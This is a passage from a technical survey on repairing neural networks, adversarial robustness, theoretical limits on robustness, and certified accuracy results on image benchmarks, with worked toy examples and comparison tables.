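A positive score means class A. The unit switches on at x = 1, and the score crosses zero at x = 1.5. At x = 2 the score is −1, so the network outputs B. Suppose the correct class there is A, and we want a score of at least 0.5.

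The unit's two weights, 2 and −2, determine both where it switches on and how fast the score falls after that. This makes repair hard, because changing the weights can also switch the unit on or off at the input we are trying to fix. For this reason, repairing even a single layer is NP-hard.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two roles by keeping two copies of the weights. The first copy never changes and only decides whether the unit is on. The second copy, which we can call v and c, sets the value. For x above 1, the score is now 1 − (vx + c), so the requirement at x = 2 becomes

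2v + c ≤ 0.5.

This is linear in v and c. The left side is currently 2, and the smallest total change that satisfies the requirement lowers v from 2 to 1.25.

The same method works for deep networks. The first copy fixes which units are on for a given input, so the scores at that input are linear in the weights of any one layer of the second copy. Each required answer adds a few linear constraints on those weights, and solving a linear program either finds the smallest change to that layer that satisfies them all or shows that none exists.

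A repair can also cover a whole region of inputs, because it doesn't move the edges of the network's linear regions. Within each linear region the score is linear, so its lowest value is at a corner. In the example, the repaired score falls from 1.75 just above x = 1 to 0.5 at x = 2, and checking those two ends is enough to cover every input between them. For larger networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the linear regions only along lines or on flat two-dimensional slices of the input space.

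The tests covered three networks. The digit repairs covered lines from a clean image to a foggy version of it, including every amount of fog in between. The photographs were unaltered images that classifiers often get wrong.

| Network | Parameters | What the repair covered | Accuracy lost elsewhere | Effect on similar failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SqueezeNet, nine classes | 727,626 | 752 photographs | 5.3 points | Not tested |
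| Digit classifier | 88,010 | 100 lines | 2.4 points | Accuracy in fog rose from 19.5% to 62.4% |
| ACAS Xu aircraft network | 13,350 | 10 slices | None found | 5,176 of 5,466 fixed |

Fine-tuning lowered SqueezeNet's accuracy by 13 to 15 points, and it made 650 of the aircraft network's 5,466 correct answers wrong. On the digits, its results depended on the learning rate. One setting reduced ordinary accuracy by 31 points, but another reduced it by only 3.2 and raised accuracy in fog to 79.5%, well above what provable repair achieved. Provable repair's guarantee covers every point on the 100 lines, but it doesn't imply better results on other foggy digits.

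### Repair without a second copy

Two copies of the weights double the size of the network, and they can make its score jump. In the example, the score is 1 at x = 1 and 1.75 just above it. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid both problems by keeping the ordinary network and adding constraints that stop units from switching at the repaired inputs. Here the unit must stay on at x = 2, so

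0 ≤ 2w + b ≤ 0.5,

where w and b are the unit's ordinary weights. Changing w to 1.25 works again. The unit now switches on at x = 1.6, and the score has no jump.

These constraints rule out some valid repairs, such as switching the unit off at x = 2, so a failed search doesn't prove that no repair exists. But they let the method adjust the weights of one layer and the constant terms of every later layer together. Tao and colleagues applied it to image classifiers as large as VGG-19 and ResNet-152. To repair a whole region, it needs a list of the region's corners, which rules out the usual perturbation balls, such as an L-infinity ball around a CIFAR-10 image, which has 2³⁰⁷² corners.

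### Patching one region

Another way to limit side effects is to leave the original weights unchanged. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) adds a small network that corrects the output in the linear region containing the failing input. The correction fades to zero just outside that region.

On a simplified aircraft network, Fu and Li repaired up to 87 faulty regions this way without breaking any of the 79 correct regions they checked, and accuracy stayed at about 98%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method broke up to 66% of the correct regions and lowered accuracy to 70.5% when applied to the last layer, but it broke at most 8% when applied to the first. However, each of Fu and Li's patches added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700, nearly twice as many as the original network had.

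The patches also seem to fix little beyond their targets. Repairing 100 misclassified test images of handwritten digits raised test accuracy from 98% to 99%, but the test set has 10,000 images, so those 100 account for the entire gain. An image and its adversarial example usually lie in different linear regions, so patching one usually doesn't affect the other.

According to Fu and Li's theorems, the method always finds a correct repair and never breaks a neighbouring region that meets the same requirement. The second guarantee does not apply if the neighbour belongs to a different class, and a continuous correction will usually extend slightly into that region. In later work, Tao and Thakur (2024) report in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* that the method has been shown to be neither sound nor complete, and *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices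 through Neural Network Repair* (2023) found that the patches made a robot controller perform significantly worse inside the repaired regions.

### Repairing a whole perturbation ball

Tao and Thakur's own method computes bounds much as a verifier does, without listing corners or regions, but treats some of the weights as unknowns. Suppose an input number lies between 1 and 3 and its weight w is unknown. The largest possible product is either w or 3w, so any number that is at least w and at least 3w is a safe upper bound, and both conditions are linear in w. In later layers the method lets only the constant terms change, which keeps all the conditions linear. A linear program then finds a small change to the network for which the bounds certify the entire ball.

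They used this to make a CIFAR-10 classifier with 17.2 million parameters provably robust within an L-infinity radius of 0.5/255 around each of 50 foggy images it had misclassified. The alternatives in the table also end with a proof, because they fine-tune the network until a verifier confirms robustness around all 50 images. The last column shows the number of correct answers on 200 versions of the same images with more or less fog.

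| Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Other versions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 79.2% | 75.8% | – |
| Linear program | 75.3% | 71.5% | 189 |
| Fine-tuning with the property as a penalty | 73.6% | 70.4% | 197 |
| Fine-tuning with SABR | 57.1% | 52.7% | 200 |

Even the best of these repairs lowered accuracy by 4 points on a test set of 10,000 images, so fixing 50 images meant about 400 fewer correct answers. Accuracy fell less, from 84.1% to 83.5%, for a 12-layer BERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. The method certified all 66 test sentences at a radius of 0.0001, but 60 of them already had certificates.

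More recent methods extend repair to other properties. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use interval bounds to repair discrimination between individuals, and report that the repair generalises to up to 93% of the input space. Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, constrain a network's gradients instead of its answers, and have tried this on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. *DeepProv* (2025), which offers no proof, raised a digit classifier's accuracy under projected gradient descent from 3.5% to 73.8%, but repairs made for one attack gave only partial protection against others.

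### What the certificate covers

A repair certificate covers only the listed inputs or regions, and only for the repaired weights. A later repair can undo an earlier one unless it includes the old requirements as constraints. A repair also invalidates certificates issued before it, so the developer has to verify those inputs again. Fu and Li's patches are a partial exception, since they leave the function unchanged away from the patched regions.

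In principle, a developer could alternate between repair and verification until no failures are left. Goldberger and colleagues tried this on an ACAS Xu network, adding each new counterexample to the list of inputs to fix before repairing again. They stopped after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur's aircraft repair took 21 seconds, but it guaranteed the property only on ten slices of a five-dimensional space, and 290 of the similar failures remained.

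A repair also requires someone to write down the right requirement. Tao and Thakur point out that this may be impossible for a chatbot, because nobody can yet define "safe" as a set of numerical constraints.

### Why a fix can open a gap elsewhere

The one-neuron repair moved the decision boundary from 1.5 to 2.4. The network now misclassifies an input at 2.2 that belongs to B, which it classified correctly before the repair. It still classifies another B input, at 2.6, correctly, but that input's distance to the boundary has shrunk from 1.1 to 0.2. Because the boundary separates two classes, moving it away from an input in one class moves it towards inputs in the other.

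The repair creates no new weakness if the A and B inputs are far enough apart, as they would be if the nearest B input were at 4. But if 2 belongs to A and 2.2 belongs to B, their distances to the boundary can't add up to more than 0.2, whatever the weights.

The loss of 400 images on CIFAR-10 is more likely due to shared weights than to overlap between the balls around different images. The network uses the same weights for every image, so a change made for foggy images also moves the decision boundary near clear ones. Overlap is an unlikely cause because, at a radius of 0.5/255, the balls around two photographs overlap only if the photographs match to within one brightness step in every pixel.

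### Robust to one kind of change, weak to another

The same conflict arises between kinds of perturbation. Suppose each input has one strong number and 100 weak ones. The strong number is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and each weak number is 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. An attacker with an L-infinity radius of 0.2 can reverse every weak number but can only lower the strong one to 0.8. An attacker with an L1 radius of 2 can reverse either the strong number or ten weak ones. A classifier that uses only the strong number resists the first attacker, and one that adds up the weak numbers resists the second.

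No classifier can resist both attackers at these radii, because they can turn inputs from different classes into the same input, and a classifier can give that input only one label. The first attacker can change an A input so that its strong number is 0.8 and its weak numbers are −0.1. The second can change a B input to those same values, with a total change of 1.8. Halving both radii removes the conflict.

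In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that, in a simple statistical setting, there must be a trade-off between robustness to different kinds of perturbation. The result covers several distance measures and spatial changes such as rotations. They found similar trade-offs on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Defences against one kind of perturbation sometimes made a network more vulnerable to another.

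One response is to train against several kinds of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh did this with L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks on handwritten digits, and reached only 50% robust accuracy. Networks trained against a single kind did better against that kind. Part of the shortfall came from misleading gradients, which weakened the attacks used in training, rather than from conflict between the three goals.

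Attackers can also combine perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh lowered accuracy further by splitting one allowance between two kinds of perturbation. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) argues that a real attacker could use the full allowance for each kind instead of splitting one. It also describes a later form of adversarial training that targets such combinations directly.

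### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training amounts to repair on a very large scale, since it repeatedly corrects the network's answers around every training input, but those corrections may not carry over to new inputs. In ordinary training, developers can usually continue for as long as they like with little harm to accuracy on new data. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that fitting the training set too closely greatly reduced robustness on new images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports this effect in four standard image collections, including ImageNet, and under both L-infinity and L2 attacks.

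None of the standard remedies tested, including penalties on the weights and altered copies of the training images, did much better alone than stopping training early. New images may help more than altered copies, as generated images did for the Lipschitz network LipNeXt.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that robust overfitting is avoidable in principle. If the data are good, the classes are well separated and the perturbations are small enough, infinitely many large networks fit the adversarial training set almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new inputs. Even then, some gap remains between robustness on training data and on new data. The proof constructs these networks directly, so it doesn't show that adversarial training would find one.

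## Are there limits that no training method can pass?

Shi and colleagues' result is encouraging, but other theorems imply limits on robustness, and several apply to every classifier, regardless of its design or training. These theorems all rest on assumptions about the data that real images may or may not meet.

### How a few errors can be close to most inputs

Suppose each number in an input is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, shows that the fewest inputs lie within any given distance of an error when all the errors are on one side of a flat boundary, for example if the classifier is wrong whenever the first number is above 2.33. Even in this best case, half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, because half have a first number above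 zero.

The distance of 2.33 is the same in any number of dimensions, but inputs get longer as dimensions are added. A typical input with 3,072 numbers has length √3,072 ≈ 55, so for half of all inputs, the nearest error is at most about 4% of the input's length away. For 99% of inputs, the nearest error is within a distance of 4.65. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only raises the distance for half of all inputs from 2.33 to 4.75.

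*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a similar case with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The classifier must tell whether a point lies on the inner sphere, of radius 1, or the outer one, of radius 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. By the paper's theorem, even with an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.23, so the network was not far from the best possible for its accuracy.

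This theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors. A simpler network, with squared units that suit spheres, learned the task perfectly when trained on unlimited fresh data, and it had no adversarial examples on the spheres. Robustness is therefore possible on this dataset, but only for a classifier with extremely few errors.

### Bounds for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound that doesn't depend on the error rate. Take inputs whose numbers all lie between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of this cube. The other classes then hold at least half, and in many dimensions almost every point of the cube is a short step from any region that large. At least a share

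1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

of the class's inputs are therefore misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different answer. Here U is the class's highest density, compared with an even spread over the cube. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of inputs.

The formula's weakness is its dependence on U. Suppose a class of CIFAR-10-sized images uses only half of each pixel value's range. U is then at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε exceeds 18, which is large compared with a typical CIFAR-10 image's length of 29. Real photographs are even more concentrated because neighbouring pixels tend to match, so their U is larger.

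The cube theorem also implies little about L-infinity attacks. A classifier that only checks whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5 splits the cube in half, and 94% of inputs drawn uniformly from it are more than 8/255 from the classifier's boundary.

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) made the more realistic assumption that a smooth function, called a generator, produces each image from a list of Gaussian random numbers. If the generator magnifies changes by at most a factor of L and no class has more than half of the images, then a change of length 2L is enough to make the classifier give a different answer for over 80% of images.

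The estimated smoothness of a CIFAR-10 generator that uses 100 random numbers per image implies that, for a quarter of its images, any classifier must have a harmful change no longer than 10% of the image's length. The measured length was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the bound leaves room for a 50-fold improvement over the latter.

The bound also applies to a classifier that is always right. In that case, the nearby image with a different answer belongs to another class, so it isn't an adversarial example. Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if human vision resists small changes, natural images can't come from a very smooth generator that takes very many random numbers as input.

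*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar geometry to the network instead of the data. It proves that various convolutional networks have adversarial examples when their weights are random. Training changes the weights, so the result does not establish a limit on trained networks.

### How images might escape

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that high dimensionality alone does not make a problem fragile. Enlarging a handwritten digit by turning each pixel into a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels doubles every L2 distance, including the length of the image and the best achievable distance to the boundary, so the smallest harmful change stays the same size relative to the image. They also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have about as many dimensions. The CIFAR-10 classifier was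 far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suspect this is because photographs vary more, which lowers U.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts most of its probability into a very small volume. This is because a class's robust inputs must lie at least ε, the maximum perturbation size, inside the region the classifier assigns to that class, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. For example, shrinking a 3,072-dimensional ball from radius 1 to 0.9 leaves less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of its volume.

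Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes may concentrate in the same place. But if the regions where the classes concentrate stay apart even when an attacker perturbs the inputs, a robust classifier exists. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1. Class A's distances from a chosen point are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, and class B covers the rest of the sphere. A hyperplane separates the two classes. In many dimensions, an attacker with a radius of 0.01 can push about a tenth of A across it and almost none of B, so robust accuracy is about 95%. The sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' bound places no limit on robustness here because A's density has no upper limit.

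Pal and colleagues prove that suitable data can escape the bounds, but they don't prove that photographs do. The evidence on real images is indirect. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images, with an average L2 distance of 6.59 from an image to the set. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3, so the error rate alone can't explain the network's fragility. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also says that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

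### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where some loss is unavoidable. As in the earlier example of conflicting perturbations, each input has one strong number and many weak ones, but now the strong number is sometimes wrong. It is 1 for class A and −1 for class B in 95% of cases, and the reverse in the other 5%. Each of the d weak numbers comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on η for A and −η for B. With η = 3/√d, averaging the weak numbers gives the right class more than 99% of the time.

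An attacker who may change every number by 2η can make A's weak numbers look exactly like B's. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In 5% of unaltered B inputs, the strong number points to A and the weak ones to B.
2. A classifier that is right on 99% of B inputs can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%, so it answers B on at least four fifths of them.
3. After the attack, 95% of A inputs look the same as these, so the classifier answers B on at least four fifths of those too.
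4. Its robust accuracy on A is therefore at most about 19%.

More training data can't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the classifier is trained. A classifier that uses only the strong number has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, which is the best possible robust accuracy here.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the perturbed inputs are not proper adversarial examples. After the attack, the weak numbers typically give odds of about 66 million to 1 (e¹⁸ to 1) for B, while the strong number gives odds of only 19 to 1 for A. Anyone who knew the distribution would now answer B, so the correct answer has changed. The example shows a real conflict only if something other than the statistics, such as what a person sees, decides the correct answer. Human perception may be the right standard for photographs, where people ignore faint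 textures that help a classifier.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image classes are too far apart for accuracy and robustness to conflict. They measured the smallest L-infinity distance between any two training images from different classes.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
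| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class of the nearest example is right everywhere within r of every input. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual radius. The measurements for the house numbers and ImageNet exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

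These distances are less impressive than they look, because two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. Almost any two unrelated photographs are that far apart, even two photographs of dogs. The measurement shows that some function classifies all these training images robustly, but a new photograph of a dog may be closer to a training image of a cat than to any training image of a dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution.

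A more exact approach is to count the inputs of one class that an attacker could make identical to inputs of another, since a classifier must get one of each such pair wrong. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses this idea to develop bounds that hold even for classifiers that make no ordinary errors. Yang and colleagues report that earlier estimates of this kind put the unavoidable error at zero for standard datasets at typical radii. Those estimates use a finite set of images, so they too may miss overlap that a larger set would reveal.

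### A ceiling from ambiguous images

Even the best possible classifier will sometimes mislabel an ambiguous image, such as a blurred photograph that could show a cat or the back of a dog. Its error rate is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness increases this error, because each input's label must in effect apply to every point in a ball around it. Where balls from different classes overlap, the labels conflict. On a synthetic dataset with a known distribution, they calculated an upper bound of 85.7% on certified robust accuracy, and certified training reached 84.2%.

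For CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, they calculated a ceiling of 67.49%, when the best certified accuracy was 62.84%. The record in Ladner and colleagues' list has since reached 66.0%, which might suggest that progress is almost over. There are good reasons to doubt the figure:

- The adversarially trained teacher of Melis and colleagues kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at this radius. The ceiling is supposed to cover every classifier, with or without a certificate, so either the attack missed about 5% of the test images or the ceiling is too low.
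- Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun estimated it by spreading each sample image into the space around it, and the amount of overlap depends on how far they spread it.
- The formula can give a ceiling that is too low even when the distribution is known. Suppose every A input is at 0, every B input is at 2.5 and the radius is 1. A boundary at 1.25 gives 100% robust accuracy. The formula spreads A over the interval from −1 to 1 and B over 1.5 to 3.5, then rejects whatever lies within 1 of the other class. This removes a quarter of each class and gives a ceiling of 75%. In effect, it counts part of the perturbation twice.

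In reply to the separation argument, Zhang and Sun point out that people disagreed about the labels of over a third of CIFAR-10 images in one re-annotation. This ambiguity limits accuracy, but they estimate the Bayes error without perturbations at only about 5% or less. The rest of the gap below 100% accuracy comes from the estimated overlap.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers a weaker requirement, that most points in the ball, rather than all, must keep the right answer. The limit is then the same as for strict robustness at a much smaller radius.

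### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

A network can fit n training examples with roughly n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes far more. Let d be the number of dimensions, p the number of parameters and L the Lipschitz constant, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1. Apart from constants and logarithms, any network that fits the data more closely than the noise in the labels allows must have

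L ≥ √(nd/p).

Keeping L near 1 therefore requires about nd parameters. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. With only 50,000 parameters, L would have to be at least 55.

The proof assumes that the inputs are concentrated in much the same sense as Gaussian data, that the labels contain some randomness, and that small changes to the parameters change the function only slightly. The values of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L cluster tightly around their average, so the function can't be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. The chance that it fits n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

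The rate can't be improved much, because a function that adds a smooth bump around each training input fits any labels and needs only n(d + 1) numbers. Training a large network and then distilling it into a small one doesn't avoid the law, since it applies to the small network too.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops two of them, including the assumption that the inputs are concentrated. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and data with dependent examples.

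The figure of 154 million parameters is a scaling estimate, and nobody has proved that CIFAR-10 needs that many. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* states the law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. To keep L at 1, this version requires at most 154 million/512², or fewer than 600, parameters. Real images also vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which lowers the effective d.

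Bubeck and Sellke applied the rule to handwritten digits, guessing an effective dimension between 15 and 150. It predicted 1 to 10 million parameters, while experiments by Mądry and colleagues had found good robustness with 0.2 to 3 million. For ImageNet it predicted 10 to 100 billion, far more than any robust network had at the time. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

In a rough later check of the law, enlarging LipNeXt past 154 million parameters raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a small radius but lowered it at a larger one. This doesn't contradict the law, which sets a minimum size for fitting noisy labels but doesn't guarantee robustness above that size. The law also doesn't apply if developers stop training before the network fits the noise. This is consistent with Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping works best against robust overfitting.

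### Too few examples, too little computing time

Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists and the network can represent it. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 93% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 44% on new ones. Adding dropout to a related method raised its robust accuracy on new images from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering ordinary accuracy, so at least part of the apparent trade-off between robustness and accuracy came from poor generalisation.

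Theory suggests why robustness needs more examples. When a classifier learns from few examples, each of its weights is partly signal and partly noise. On an ordinary input, the noise in thousands of weights mostly cancels, but an L-infinity attacker can make it add up, as with the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* describes a 2018 theorem for two overlapping Gaussian classes. The theorem shows that robust learning can take more examples than ordinary learning by a factor that grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of inputs. If the constant were 1, the factor would be about 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

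The theorem covers one simple kind of data, but results on real images are consistent with it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. LipNeXt's gains from generated images are also consistent with the theorem.

Even with enough examples, finding a robust classifier may take too long. Yang and colleagues describe a 2018 construction by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn in which finding an accurate classifier is much easier than finding one that is also robust.

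For example, suppose an image of black and white pixels contains a long message, one more pixel holding an encrypted function of that message, and a faint grey mark. The extra pixel and the mark both give the class. An ordinary learner relies on the mark, which an attacker can easily reverse. Someone with the secret key could compute the class from the black and white pixels, which small changes can't flip. If new images lack the extra pixel, a learner without the key would have to break the encryption to do the same.

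Such barriers usually depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and nobody has shown that the classes of photographs are hidden in this way. People can recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that the classes aren't hidden. Pal and colleagues point out that their existence theorem is compatible with these hardness results because it doesn't provide a general way to find the classifier.

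### A general theory of escape

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, October 2026) proposes a common framework for questions of this kind. It defines an input's escape energy as the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that moves the input to the decision boundary. Under L2 distance, the input (3, 1) to the toy classifier has an escape energy of 1.6. The escape set contains all inputs whose escape energy is at most δ, and the theory studies how the probability of this set grows with δ. In these terms, a concentration theorem shows that the probability grows quickly.

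The framework distinguishes between whether a boundary is nearby and whether an attack can reach it. This distinction is useful, but Athalye and colleagues had already shown it in real defences in their work on obfuscated gradients.

Huang describes the theory's scope as "structural rather than algorithmic", and the theory doesn't set a new limit on training. It gives no numerical ceiling for a dataset and no method for computing escape energies in a large network. It also assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface and that the escape energy varies continuously. These simplifications are reasonable but hard to check for photographs. The theory's value will depend on whether researchers can use it to derive bounds that they could not derive with older methods.

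### What could get past each limit?

The limits differ in what they restrict and in what would remove them.

| Limit | Where it comes from | What could get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data: overlap | An attacker can make inputs from different classes identical | A smaller radius or more informative inputs, but no training method |
| Data: quantity | Noise in the learned weights helps the attacker | More examples, or built-in knowledge about the task |
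| Size | A small network can't fit noisy labels smoothly | More parameters, cleaner labels or early stopping |
| Computation | A robust classifier exists but is hard to find | More computing time or a better search |
| Proof | Exact verification can be slow, relaxations can be loose, and smoothing loses L-infinity radius as dimensions grow | Networks designed for a particular kind of certificate |

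Only overlap between classes limits the robustness of every possible classifier. At the usual perturbation radii, there is little evidence that this overlap explains much of the shortfall in robustness on standard image datasets. It must matter at large enough radii, because at an L-infinity radius of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image completely grey.

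## How much robustness has been certified, and against what?

No known theorem rules out a classifier that resists most attacks on standard images at the radii researchers usually test, but real networks still fall well short. The table below lists some of the best published results as of late 2026. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the CIFAR-10 network with the highest accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT, their certified training method, with others, including SortNet, a Lipschitz network that does well under L-infinity distance. The MTL-IBP figure comes from the 2026 verification contest. Hu and colleagues reported the LipNeXt results, from networks with 512 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and two billion for ImageNet. The L2 smoothing results are from Hedayatnia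 and colleagues, and the L1 result is an older one listed for comparison by Lin and colleagues.

| Images | Distance and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 93.7% | 73.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
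| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | – | – | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | – | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1 | Smoothing with a denoiser | – | – | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1, 1 | Smoothing with uniform noise | – | – | 59.4% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | Adversarial training (mid-2024) | – | 59.6% | – |
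| ImageNet | L2, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Smoothing with a denoiser | – | – | 64% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 33 percentage points below the best accuracy under attack. A better verifier would add little to the certified accuracy of networks produced by certified training. The AD-CERT network has 36.7% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certifies 35.8%, so fewer than 1% of images are undecided. The bigger problem is that the network misclassifies 46% of unaltered images. A better verifier could help much more with adversarially trained networks, which today's verifiers can rarely certify at all.

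Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy. Shpilevskiy and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier that was 88.6% accurate, and its accuracy fell to 70%, 60% and 48% at three noise levels.

Lin and colleagues report much higher certified accuracy under L1 for their faster method, with 85.0% at a radius of 1 and 81.0% at a radius of 3. Ordinary smoothing with uniform noise falls from 59.4% to 29.2% over the same range. The table leaves out their results because the certificates depend on a linear approximation of the network. Certified accuracy rarely falls so little when the radius triples, so someone should attack these classifiers at the larger radii.

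### Why the rows don't form a ranking

A certificate for one distance often covers another only at a much smaller radius. LipNeXt's L2 radius of 0.14 on CIFAR-10 guarantees robustness to L-infinity changes of only 0.14/√3,072 ≈ 0.0025, less than one brightness step. Conversely, an L-infinity certificate at 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 0.031, because an attacker could put the whole L2 change into a single input value. LipNeXt's 81.7% and SortNet's 40.4% therefore measure robustness to different kinds of change, and neither figure implies the other.

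The ranking of methods can also change with the radius. SortNet certifies more images than AD-CERT at 8/255, but fewer at 2/255 (56.9% against 65.1%). Among Lipschitz networks trained without generated images, the older AOL design certifies fewer CIFAR-10 images than LipNeXt at an L2 radius of 0.14 (64.0% against 73.2%), but more at 0.42 (49.0% against 43.3%).

A direct comparison needs the same images, distance and radius. The last two rows of the table meet this condition, and smoothing does much better, although its 64% comes from only 100 images.

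### How far can adversarial training go?

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. Bartoldson and colleagues then raised it to 73.71%, which Brau and colleagues still cited as the best result in October 2026. That result tops the undated list on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026), which drew on the leaderboard in July 2026, used 98 robust models for this radius, none newer than 2024.

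Some RobustBench scores fell when researchers adapted the attack to the defence. A modified version of the record network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a better attack. Another defence's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attack included examples transferred from the network that the defence was built on.

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted formulas for the loss. The simplest has the form

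loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Poorer generated images make both B and E larger.

Judging by the formulas, the previous record network was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million scored about one point higher with the same compute. The record run used 500 million training samples and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

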